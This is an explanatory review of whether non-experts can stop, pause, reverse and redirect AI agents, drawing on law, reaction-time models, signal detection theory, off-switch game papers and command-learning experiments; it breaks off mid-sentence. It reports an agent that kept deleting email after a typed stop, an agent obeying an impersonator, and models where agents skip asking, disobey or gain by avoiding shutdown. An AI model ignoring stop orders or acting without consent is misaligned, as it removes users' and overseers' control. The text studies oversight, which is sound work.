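# Can non-experts reliably stop and redirect AI agents?

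## What stop, reverse and redirect signals are

An AI agent is a software system or robot that carries out a task of many steps without asking for permission at each one. Some agents write and run code, and computer-use agents work through a browser or desktop as a person would. A robot that fetches or sorts things is also an agent if it chooses its own steps. Many of the people who supervise these systems are simply their users. Agents ask them for approval during the work, and the companies that sell the systems tell them to check the results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this practice blurs the line between user and overseer.

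When an agent goes wrong, its overseer needs a way to intervene. Can people without technical training learn a small set of commands for this, and do they use them correctly and in time? The answer depends a good deal on the command, because the person giving it has to do very different things for each one.

### Five kinds of intervention

Take an agent that is filing a month of receipts into folders, one for each client.

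| Intervention | Effect | What the person must specify | With the receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent ceases to act and does not resume by itself | Nothing | "Stop" |
| Pause | The agent ceases to act but keeps the task | Nothing now; later, whether to resume | "Wait" |
| Reverse | The agent undoes what it did, or moves back the way it came | A starting point to return to | "Put things back as they were before the March folder" |
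| Redirect | The agent continues with a changed goal, object, direction or method | The new target | "File them by date instead" |
| Takeover | The person does the next steps in place of the agent | Nothing to the agent, but the person must know what to do | The person files the rest by hand |

A person can stop an agent with one button, without knowing what the fault is or even what the agent was trying to do. Carrying out the stop can be more complicated. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study ranging from escalators to AI agents, that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the very release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Software has milder versions of the same problem. For example, an agent halted halfway through moving files may leave half of them in each place. Somebody has to work out beforehand how to halt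 the agent safely, and the person at the button is badly placed to do it.

A pause and a stop look the same for the first few seconds, but a paused agent still has its instructions and perhaps its passwords, and a stray click may restart it.

Reversing an agent's actions is harder than the word "undo" suggests. An undo button returns to a preset state, usually the one before the last action, which doesn't help if the fault began ten actions ago. Some actions, such as sending an email or dropping a glass, can't be reversed. Perez adds, drawing on a survey of agent security, that many deployed agents have no way to roll back what they did.

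A redirect requires the person to put the most into words. They have to see what is wrong, know what would be right, and express it so that the agent interprets it as intended. "Not that one", for example, rules out one object but leaves all the others as possible choices. A takeover requires few words or none, but the person must be able to do the task and understand where the agent left off.

### Who counts as a non-expert

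A non-expert overseer is a person who supervises an agent without training in how it works or in supervising it. The definition doesn't specify how well the person knows the task, and it shouldn't, because someone can understand the task without understanding the agent, or the reverse. For example, a bookkeeper watching an agent file receipts can see at a glance that one is from last year, but may not know whether a typed message interrupts the agent's current action or waits until that action is finished.

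Practice in supervising is separate from both. People gain it by spending hours watching a system that is nearly always right and catching its occasional errors. The bookkeeper and the programmer may both lack this practice.

The distinction between knowing the system and knowing the task matters for interpreting experiments, many of which recruit programmers, laboratory members or trained operators. Mitchell and colleagues, who base their argument on other people's studies, treat solid knowledge of the task as a precondition for intervening in a fast-moving system and for taking over when it fails. They also report that experts rely too heavily on AI when they work slightly outside their field. Their example is an experienced developer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language, and who therefore knows the system but only partly knows the task. Results from such a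 participant may be some evidence of whether a non-expert can press the right key, but little evidence of whether a non-expert can tell that it needs pressing.

### Five steps from fault to effect

An intervention succeeds only if the person notices the fault, decides to act and produces the right signal, and the system receives that signal and responds in time to prevent the harm. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe similar conditions for the overseer, who needs enough control over the system, suitable "epistemic access" (a way to find out what is going on) and fitting intentions. Access affects whether the person notices the fault, intentions affect whether they decide to act, and control affects whether the signal arrives and works. None of these conditions specifically covers producing the signal, the step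 that a lesson in commands trains most directly.

Faults are hard to notice partly because they may have no clear beginning. Perez describes the common failure in realistic settings as drift, in which the agent takes small, sensible-looking steps until it has done something it shouldn't. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitoring program flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred, so there were warning signs. Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents produce intermediate material faster than users can meaningfully review it, so it is much less certain that a person would have noticed those signs.

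The person then decides whether to stop the agent. Stopping a faulty action is a hit, failing to stop one is a miss, and stopping a sound one is a false alarm. Someone who stops the agent at every oddity will miss few faulty actions but get little done. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically.

People can fail to produce a stop signal even when the only signal is a single marked button. Perez recounts a case from February 2026 in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt, caught in the steps, tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. Two of them noticed that something was wrong and decided to act, but they pulled at him briefly instead of stopping the escalator. A transit employee finally pressed the button, and the man died ten days later. This is one case,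 and an escalator is not an agent, but the failure can't be blamed on a command that was hard to learn.

Whether the system receives the signal depends on where the signal goes. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the program around it, which turns that output into actions and holds the accounts and passwords. If the interface passes the word "stop" to the model as text, whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds. In the OpenClaw inbox incident, the agent kept deleting email after its user had typed a stop. A control that closes the account or cuts the connection acts on the program and halts it whatever the model produces. An agent can also obey a signal it should reject. In another case Perez reports, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

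The last step depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a fault and the harm it would cause. Noticing the fault, deciding what to do and sending the signal all use some of this time, and so does the machine's response. A train, for example, needs its braking distance however quickly somebody pulls the handle. Perez warns that when an agent is spread over several services, halting it at one point may leave its activity running at another.

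Because each step depends on the ones before it, the overall success rate is the product of five conditional rates. Here is an invented example. Overseers notice 60% of faults. Having noticed, they decide to act 90% of the time; having decided, they produce the right signal 98% of the time; the system receives 95% of those signals; and 90% of the received signals take effect in time. Then

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.45.

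More than half of the faults get through, although four of the five rates are at least 90%. If a training course made everyone's signals perfect, the 0.98 would become 1, and the share of faults stopped would rise to 46%. If the designers instead helped people notice 90% of faults, it would rise to 68%. Overseers who notice 60% of faults can stop at most 60% of them, even if every other step is perfect.

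The product counts only hits, so it would be very high for a person who stopped everything. It also allows only one attempt, whereas a person who sees the agent carry on may try again. The rates also interact. If people notice the extra faults late, so that only half of those signals take effect in time, the total is about 58% rather than 68%. The 98% figure is for something like a stop button. If people produced the right redirect only half the time, with the other rates as at the start, the total would be 23%, and perfect production would double it. Practice with the redirect command itself might therefore help a great deal.

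### Learnability

Learnability is how quickly new users learn to use a command correctly and how well they retain that ability. Researchers usually measure first-use success, the share of people who get a command right on the first attempt, either with no instruction or after a fixed amount of it. They also measure trials to criterion, the number of attempts a person needs to reach a preset standard, such as nine correct out of ten. They count errors too, though the kind of error matters as much as the number. Pressing pause instead of stop confuses two commands, whereas giving a redirect with the wrong target is a mistake about content, which practising the command word won't fix. To measure retention, researchers repeat the test after a period without practice.

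With only two or three commands, nearly everyone soon scores close to 100% on a learnability test, so the test can no longer distinguish a good design from a mediocre one. Retention may matter more here than in most software, because an overseer of a reliable agent might go for weeks without stopping anything. The experimenter also usually tells participants when to stop the machine or which command to give. This tests whether they can produce the command, but not whether they would notice a problem and decide to act, so a command that scores as highly learnable can still go unused when it is needed.

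### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 4(e) on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Point 4(d) adds the ability to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provision does not mention redirecting a system, though "intervene" is broad enough to cover it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (those who use the system under their own authority) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use when they have reason to think the system may present a risk. These duties do not apply yet. The European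 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, set the date at 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which the European Commission says include education, employment and critical infrastructure, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The same regulation moves machinery, including many robots, under separate rules, where equivalent requirements are to apply by August 2028.

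These rules do not cover many non-experts. The Act's definition of a deployer, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, and Langer and colleagues confirm that private end-users have no duty of oversight under the Act. Under the July regulation, employers that use AI must support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

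Perez criticizes the Act for requiring a capacity to halt while specifying almost nothing about its use. The duties leave open who may order a halt, and what evidence and expertise they need. They also leave open what follows when a stop fails, comes too late or was a mistake, and when operation may resume. Neither article sets what share of faults an overseer must catch or how quickly, so a company could meet the training requirement without measuring whether its overseers stop anything. Other jurisdictions have done less. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined, seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, concern halting the system itself while it runs.

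Perez also examined some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded each report independently, and Perez settled the disagreements on agentic systems and physical harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents retained. In 632 of these, a stop was possible in principle but not available, mostly because no one had the legal authority to compel it. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not.

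Among unstopped incidents, those involving agents seem more likely to have had a stop available that went unused. Perez classed 120 incidents as agentic. About 32% of these were stopped, leaving 82 that were not. In 35 of the 82, no stop was available, mostly for technical reasons. By subtraction, a stop was available but unused in the other 47, or 57%, compared with 35% across all unstopped incidents. This difference is suggestive but weak evidence, because the coding of autonomy is among the least reliable in the data and such databases seldom include stops that quietly prevented harm. "Available" also means available to anyone, including regulators and engineers, so it is unclear how many of the 47 were failures by non-experts.

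## The theory of stopping a machine in time

In the 1980s, safety researchers wanted to know how fast an industrial robot could move while somebody stood beside it to program it. Part of the answer was how quickly that person could hit the stop button. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the time into three parts:

total time = perception time + decision time + movement time

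Perception time is how long the worker takes to see that the arm is moving and to recognise the movement as dangerous. It usually lies between 50 and 200 milliseconds, but it can be longer if the arm is small or slow, if it hardly stands out from its background, or if the worker is busy with something else. During the decision time the worker chooses whether to press the button. Movement time is how long the hand takes to get there, and for this Helander and colleagues use Fitts' law, a formula from experimental psychology:

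movement time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If I is 100 milliseconds and a button 3 cm wide is 30 cm from the hand, the movement takes 100 × log₂(10.5), or about 340 milliseconds. A button twice as wide would save about 90 milliseconds.

The worker has to finish all this before the arm arrives. An arm at distance d that moves at speed v makes contact after d/v. (The paper prints v/d, which must be a slip, since it would give the worker more time when the arm moves faster.) An American standard of the period limited a robot's slow speed to 25 cm per second. At that speed, an arm 20 cm from the worker's face arrives in 0.8 seconds. If perception takes 0.2 seconds and movement 0.34, the worker has about a quarter of a second to decide. The worker actually has less time than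 that, because the robot doesn't stop the moment somebody presses the button. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) adds the time that the robot's controller and brakes need.

A worker can also be quick enough and still get hurt, by seeing the movement and judging it harmless. Helander and colleagues therefore add two probabilities:

risk of harm = chance of a late response + chance of a wrong decision

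The two cases, responding too late and misjudging, must not overlap. For example, if a response would come too late 20% of the time, and the worker misjudges 16% of the remaining cases, the risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.16, or about 33%, and responding faster lowers only the 20%.

Helander and colleagues offered all this mainly as a framework for experiments. They left most of the perception coefficients to be estimated later, and their data came from a pilot experiment with nine men.

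### The same sum for software

The same three parts apply to software agents, but in different proportions. Suppose an agent is deleting 5 emails a second that it should have kept. Its user needs 4 seconds to notice, 2 to decide and 5 to type an instruction to stop. In those 11 seconds, the agent deletes 55 emails. A stop button that takes 1 second to press would cut the total to 7 seconds and the loss to 35 emails.

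So the button prevents 20 emails from being sent, but 30 are sent before the user's hand moves. Making the button bigger would prevent almost no more, because by Fitts' law it would shorten the hand movement by only tenths of a second. If the program also keeps working through a queue for 2 seconds after it receives the signal, it sends another 10 emails.

Designers can do more by giving users time to react before the agent acts. Suppose the agent lists the emails it is about to delete, then waits 10 seconds. A user who notices the list as quickly as they would have noticed the deletions would lose no emails if they pressed the stop button and 5 if they typed. That speed is a big assumption, since people who have approved many harmless lists may not read the next one.

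### How sure to be before stopping

Helander and colleagues use signal detection theory to describe the decision whether to stop a machine. *Beyond detection rate*, a recent introduction to the theory, explains it using a single scale of evidence. For an AI agent, the scale can be thought of as how wrong an action looks to the overseer. Faulty actions look more wrong on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound actions look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The overseer picks a cut-off on the scale, called the criterion, and stops every action above it.

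The overseer's sensitivity, written d', is how well they can tell the two groups apart. It is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the overseer is guessing. At d' = 2 the groups still overlap, but a typical faulty action looks worse than about 98% of sound ones.

The best place for the criterion depends on how rare faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the share of actions that are faulty, and measure each cost against what the right decision would have brought. The overseer does best by stopping an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty action as from a sound one, where

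β = (1 − q)/q × (cost of a false stop)/(cost of a miss).

If both groups follow normal curves of equal width, and sound actions average 0 on the scale, the criterion sits at ln(β)/d' + d'/2.

Suppose d' is 2, 1% of actions are faulty, and a miss is as bad as a false stop. Then β is 99 and the criterion is about 3.3. Faulty actions average 2 on this scale, so only those that look much worse than the average faulty action exceed the criterion, and the overseer catches about 10% of faults. Nobody with the same sensitivity could do better under these assumptions. If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as a false stop, β and the criterion both fall to 1. The overseer then catches 84% of faults, but also stops about 157 sound actions in every 1,000 actions overall.

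| Sensitivity (d') | Cost of a miss, relative to a false stop | Faults caught | False stops per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 99 times | 84% | 157 |
| 3 | Equal | 49% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 99 times | 93% | 66 |

An overseer who misses nine faults in ten may therefore be diligent and well trained. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is the one that gives the most correct decisions. Someone who never stopped anything would be right 99% of the time, and the optimal overseer is right about 99.05% of the time. If the employer considers misses much worse, it has to tell the overseer so and accept many unjustified stops. In the second row of the table, only about one stop in twenty is justified, and most people would find it hard to keep pressing the button at that rate.

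Instructions and rewards can move the criterion, but they don't make faults easier to see. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, which applies the theory to choices by monkeys, treats rewards as shifting the criterion along an unchanged scale. Helander and colleagues conclude that factory management can change the criterion with instructions and feedback, whereas sensitivity depends on how visible the danger is and how skilled the operator is. They also warn about pressure to keep the production line moving, because workers who expect trouble for stopping it will want more evidence before they press the button than the danger warrants.

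Several studies that Helander and colleagues cite found that people choose less extreme criteria than they should. The model allows for this by replacing β with mβ + (1 − m), where m = 1 means no such tendency and m = 0 means that the person ignores both rarity and cost. In the first row of the table, a person with m = 0.5 would act as if β were 50 rather than 99, catching 17% of faults and making about 1.5 false stops per 1,000 actions. Here the bias makes people stop the agent slightly too often, an error most people would accept.

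The 1987 model is incomplete because signal detection theory gives the probability of each decision but not the time it takes, which the sum requires. A longer look usually gives better evidence, so two more seconds of reading may raise the overseer's sensitivity, but in the example above the delay would affect 10 more emails. The theory in this form also assumes that sensitivity stays constant, although attention tends to fade over a long watch.

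### What an imperfect stop is worth

The analysis so far assumes that the machine stops whenever it receives the signal. But an agent that pursues a goal may have a reason not to stop, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked under what conditions such an agent would do better not to disable its off switch.

In the game, a robot is considering one action. It can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot tries to get as much value for the human as possible, but it doesn't know U and has only a probability for each possible value. The human knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot.

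A human who always decides correctly allows the action when its value, U, is positive and switches the machine off, for a value of 0, when U is negative. Waiting for the human's decision is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or of switching off.

Real overseers make mistakes, so let p(U) be the chance that the human lets an action of value U proceed. With that probability the human gets U, and otherwise 0, so waiting is worth p(U)U for any given U. Averaged over everything the robot thinks possible, it is worth E[p(U)U], where E stands for the average. If the robot doesn't wait, it can act, which is worth E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0, and it will choose the better of the two. It should therefore defer to the human when

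E[p(U)U] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. There are three cases to compare:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts alone | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| It waits for a perfect overseer | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| It waits for one who misses 40% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones | 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.40 × 50 | 6.55 |

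An overseer who misses two bad actions in five still adds about half of what a perfect one would. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that this kind of calculation works for any pattern of human error and needs only five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. (Their main theorem has a misprint in its last term, which should contain the chance that the human wrongly allows a bad action, as it does in the proof.)

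In the example, an overseer with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f adds 5h − 9f to the value of acting alone, so the robot gains by waiting only if the hit rate is more than 1.8 times the false-alarm rate. An overseer who caught the same 60% of bad actions but blocked half of the good ones would lower the value to 2.5, which is worse than acting alone. The ratio of 1.8 is also the optimal β in signal detection theory for these odds and payoffs. An overseer with d' = 2 who used this criterion would catch about 76% of bad actions, block about 10% of good ones and raise the value to 6.9.

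When bad actions are more common, the robot has to compare waiting with switching off, which is worth 0. If 30% of actions are worth −50, acting alone is worth −8 on average, so switching off is better. Waiting for the overseer who misses 40% of bad actions is worth 0.65, slightly more than switching off.

All this depends on the human's decision to stop the robot being related to the value of its action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human who presses the switch at random to lightning. Waiting for such a human never gives the robot more than it would get by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

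"The Off-Switch Game" treats human error less generally than the table above. It assumes a "noisily rational" human, who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. This person allows an action worth U with probability p(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/b)), where a larger b means a more erratic person. The assumption is doubtful for non-experts, who may be reliable about small, obvious faults but miss a disastrous one because it is hard to understand. Under this formula, anyone who missed 40% of the actions worth −50 would also block 48% of those worth +10. Waiting for that person would be worth only about 2.7, so the robot should act alone. The same miss rate therefore leads to opposite advice depending on how often the person stops good actions, and an experiment that reports only misses can't show whether the robot should wait.

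Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme example of a person who shouldn't have the off switch, a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. More generally, a robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about what the human wants. But designers can't just maximize that uncertainty, because in the simulations, increasing it past a certain point strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value the robot produced. The loss was sharper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

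### Obeying orders that may be wrong

With an off switch, a human can only let the robot continue or stop it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders the robot to take a particular action at each step, which is closer to redirecting it. The robot can follow the order or do something else. It doesn't know what the human values, but it can estimate this from the orders so far. The human usually, but not always, orders the best action.

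"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a human makes mistakes, a robot that works out what the human wants and acts on it can do better than one that follows every order literally. Complete obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. With enough orders to learn from, the robot eventually follows only the ones that are best. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because bad orders reveal less about what the human wants.

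Milli and colleagues don't conclude from this proof that agents should overrule non-experts, because it assumes the robot has a correct model of what people could care about. Suppose an agent that files receipts has a model that leaves out confidentiality. If its user tells it to leave one receipt out of a shared folder, it treats the order as a mistake because nothing in its model makes the order sensible. In simulations with ten possible actions and no human participants, robots whose models left out features that mattered obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

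The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the human's preferences. One method picks the preferences that make the past orders most probable and ignores any prior expectation. A robot using this method follows the human's first order whenever any other robot of this kind would. Misjudging how error-prone the human is doesn't change its behavior, as long as the errors have the assumed form. The same misjudgment can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, because that robot weighs the orders against its prior expectations.

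Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. The model should nearly always pass this check. If it doesn't, it probably leaves something out, and the robot should keep obeying. They advise building robots that can eventually judge which orders to follow, but that err on the side of obedience in the meantime. This advice is easiest to accept for stop orders, because obeying a mistaken stop usually loses at most the value of the task, provided that halting is safe, whereas obeying a mistaken redirect can lead the agent to do something harmful.

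### Objections to the off-switch game

When the robot is already confident, the reassuring result in the off-switch game holds only if the human is nearly always right. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks that any value between −40 and 60 is equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average and asking Alice is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking then gains only half a point, while each good booking that Alice wrongly rejects loses 45 on average. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if her answers mislead him more than about 1.2% of the time, as they would if she blocked 5% of good actions.

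One reply is that Rob is right to book if it has good reason to be confident and Alice is unreliable. Neth accepts this for a robot whose initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify a robot's goals perfectly, since it would defer to people anyway, and Neth thinks specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that refusals to defer might be very rare. Neth answers that a single refusal could be enough if the action is irreversible, and that people constantly send misleading signals about what they want.

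Neth's further objection doesn't depend on human error. A robot whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Neth also assumes, for the sake of argument, that agents follow such rules, but points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to them. This limits the objections as much as the original result. Both are more useful for deciding what designers should want than for predicting what a present-day agent will do.

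Another assumption is that the human knows everything the robot knows, which a non-expert plainly doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

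| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth 7/4. So even an assistant that shares the user's goals, working for a perfectly rational user, will sometimes act without giving the user a chance to stop it.

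The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. If communication is limited, this guarantee no longer holds, and in some cases allowing a little communication, or giving the user more information, makes the assistant defer less often. Communication with real agents is limited because users can't read everything an agent produces. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also allows for a human who can't rank the outcomes, either because their reasoning is limited or because they have several aims.

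The original game also lasts for one round, and asking the human carries no penalty. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave relax both assumptions. Suppose there are 100 rounds, action a is worth −1 and action b is worth +1. The agent proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent now knows that a is bad, but with 99 rounds left it can gain more by staying on and proposing b. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human another command, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the task. If the human says "shut down" when "wait" was available, the agent has no reason to stay on. In this model, a separate pause command makes the stop command more reliable because the agent no longer has to guess whether the human wants to reject an action or end the task.

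In practice, asking takes the person's time and attention. An assistant that asked permission to pick up each mug would be safe but useless. In the example with the overseer who misses 40% of bad actions, asking adds 2.55, so the robot should act alone if the burden of each question outweighs that gain. Freedman and Gleave suggest keeping proposals short and simple so that people can judge them accurately, but this means more questions. It may also hide drift, because each step looks harmless on its own.

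Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their game, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. With another source of that information, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the agent's other sources of information and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

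The objection that affects design most directly is that a stop has to work even when the agent's own program is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people need to be able to redirect it despite them. The off-switch result assumes that the robot has sound beliefs about human preferences, but an error could affect those beliefs. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Carey's argument, recommends systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

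In partial defence, Freedman and Gleave argue that every method fails if people implement it badly, and that the agents in their examples that didn't shut down mostly paused or waited for more information. These agents were unlikely to carry out the action the human had rejected, so Freedman and Gleave suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree. That is fair for those examples, but it doesn't cover Rob, who books the hotel without asking.

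A more recent proposal makes obedience a separate, higher-ranked goal, so it no longer has to follow from the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on deference. In Rob's case, being very confident about Alice's preferences would no longer be a reason to skip the question. The guarantees extend to multi-step tasks and to situations where neither side sees everything. They also allow for some error in the agent's learned scores and its planning, but the chance of a violation is then bounded and no longer zero.

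## Experiments on learning small sets of commands

The theory so far assumes that the overseer can produce the signal. That is nearly true when the signal is a single button, but someone who types or speaks to a machine has to find a word that the machine accepts. Psychologists studied this problem in the early 1980s, when many office workers were using a computer for the first time and had to control it with typed commands. The participants whose backgrounds were reported were mostly beginners, and in that respect they resemble today's non-expert overseers.

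### Opposites and regular patterns

In 1982 John Carroll compared sets of commands for steering a robot. The robot was imaginary, and people played the game with pencil and paper. One set used pairs of opposites and another didn't. These are four of the commands:

| What the robot does | Paired words | Unpaired words |
|---|---|---|
| Moves one step forward | ADVANCE | GO |
| Moves one step back | RETREAT | BACK |
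| Turns right | RIGHT | TURN |
| Turns left | LEFT | LEFT |

People found the paired words easier to learn. *Task-Action Grammars* (Payne and Green, 1986) reports this result without giving the size of the effect or the number of participants. Payne and Green expect the principle, which Carroll called congruence, to hold for most people and settings.

A player who remembers ADVANCE but has forgotten how to go back can work out the missing word. A player who remembers GO and LEFT has no way to work out that the robot turns right on TURN. Payne and Green make this explanation precise by counting the rules that a learner has to remember. The paired set needs three:

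- Every command is a single word.
- To move, use the word that is like "advance" but has the right direction.
- To turn, do the same with the word "right".

The unpaired set needs five rules, because after the first rule the learner has to memorize each command separately. Payne and Green predict that the language with fewer rules will be easier to learn. They first compare the number of top-level rules, which give the general form of a command, and compare the total number of rules if those are tied, as they are here. The count depends partly on who writes the rules, since several descriptions can fit the same commands. Payne and Green use the simplest description they can find and accept that some users may not see the pattern.

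For an agent, the pairs "pause/resume" and "undo/redo" would pass Carroll's test. But a learning test may not show that people can mix up opposites they know perfectly, as they do with left and right. Resuming a faulty agent by mistake is much worse than having to look up how to pause it.

Other experiments tested whether commands are easier to learn if they follow a regular pattern. Scapin (1982) used thirteen commands for office messages. In the regular version, four verbs covered all of them, so a user would CREATE a group, a reference or an appointment. In the irregular version, every command had its own verb, so the user had to FORM a group, MAKE a reference and TAKE an appointment. People did better with the regular version. Barnard, Hammond, Morton, Long and Clark (1981) had people decode secret messages using a command and two numbers for each step. Payne and Green find this experiment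 hard to interpret, but think it gives some support to the idea that if all commands share an element, it should always be in the same position.

A regular pattern can help people learn commands more than memorable letters do. Green and Payne showed this in 1984 with commands from a commercial text editor. Control-F moved the cursor forward one character and control-B moved it back, which is easy to remember. But the escape key sometimes selected a larger unit (escape-F moved forward a whole word) and sometimes reversed the direction (control-V went forward one screen and escape-V went back one). People found these commands harder to learn than a set with meaningless letters in which escape always meant "backward". The easiest set to learn had both one consistent rule and memorable letters, such as W for word.

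The pattern also has to match how people think about the task. Payne (1985) built a toy computer system for a lost property office, which let people ask about lost items, send messages and play games. One version used the same word order for every command. A second had three word orders, one for each kind of task. A third had two, but tasks of the same kind could need different orders, so a question about a dog needed a different order from a question about jewelry. The first version was the easiest to learn, and the third was harder than the second, even though it had fewer word orders.

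This suggests that an agent's stop and undo commands should work the same way whether the agent is sorting files or filling in forms. Undo can't work for every action, but the exceptions should follow a distinction users already recognize, such as whether something has left the computer.

Abbreviations need similar care. In another of Payne's experiments, people learned eighteen commands for moving symbols on a screen, and the first two letters were not enough to distinguish five of them from other commands. Payne and Green recommend shortening the words differently in each category of command, and report that the experiment supports this. An agent with only three or four commands could have the same problem, since "reverse", "redirect" and "resume" all begin with "re".

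### Everyday words and arbitrary ones

In *Natural command names and initial learning*, Landauer, Galotti and Hartwell (1983) tested whether everyday words make good command names for typists with no experience of computers. In the first study, typists wrote instructions telling someone else how to correct a text. They chose a great variety of words, and neither these words nor their ideas of the corrections matched the text editors of the time very well. In the second study, typists spent two hours learning very simple text editors with different command names. It made little difference to how well they did whether the names were words the first group had often used.

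Distinct names helped much more. When two operations required the user to type the command in different forms, people had far less difficulty if the operations had different names. Suppose an agent has a single command, "change", which halts it when typed alone but redirects it when followed by a new instruction. The shared name would hide a difference the user has to remember. By this reasoning, stop and redirect should have separate names.

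Payne and Green's theory seems to conflict with the finding about everyday words. In the theory, a familiar word such as UP takes almost no effort to learn, whereas an arbitrary letter such as N needs a rule of its own. But the theory and the finding can both be right if two hours is long enough to learn a few arbitrary names. Landauer and colleagues limit their result to the initial learning of a small set of commands.

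Training can make up for a badly chosen command name, but most users of consumer software get none, and many people who use agents will never get two hours of practice. They may first try to stop an agent when it is already doing damage, and then the first word they think of has to work.

In *Learning and remembering command names* (1982), Black and Moran argue that designers can't simply ask beginners what the commands should be. They write, in a passage quoted by Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984), that people new to computers "are not good designers". Good and colleagues instead watched what beginners typed and changed the program to fit.

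### How often two people choose the same word

*The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (Furnas, Landauer and Gomez, 1987) measured how much people vary in the words they spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favored the same word less than 20% of the time. If a program accepts only its designer's favorite word, new users will therefore fail to guess it 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

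Designers of gestures and voice commands can measure the same thing with a guessability study. They show people an effect, such as a drone coming to a halt, and ask each person to propose a signal for it. If N people take part, and n₁ of them propose one signal, n₂ another and so on, the agreement score is

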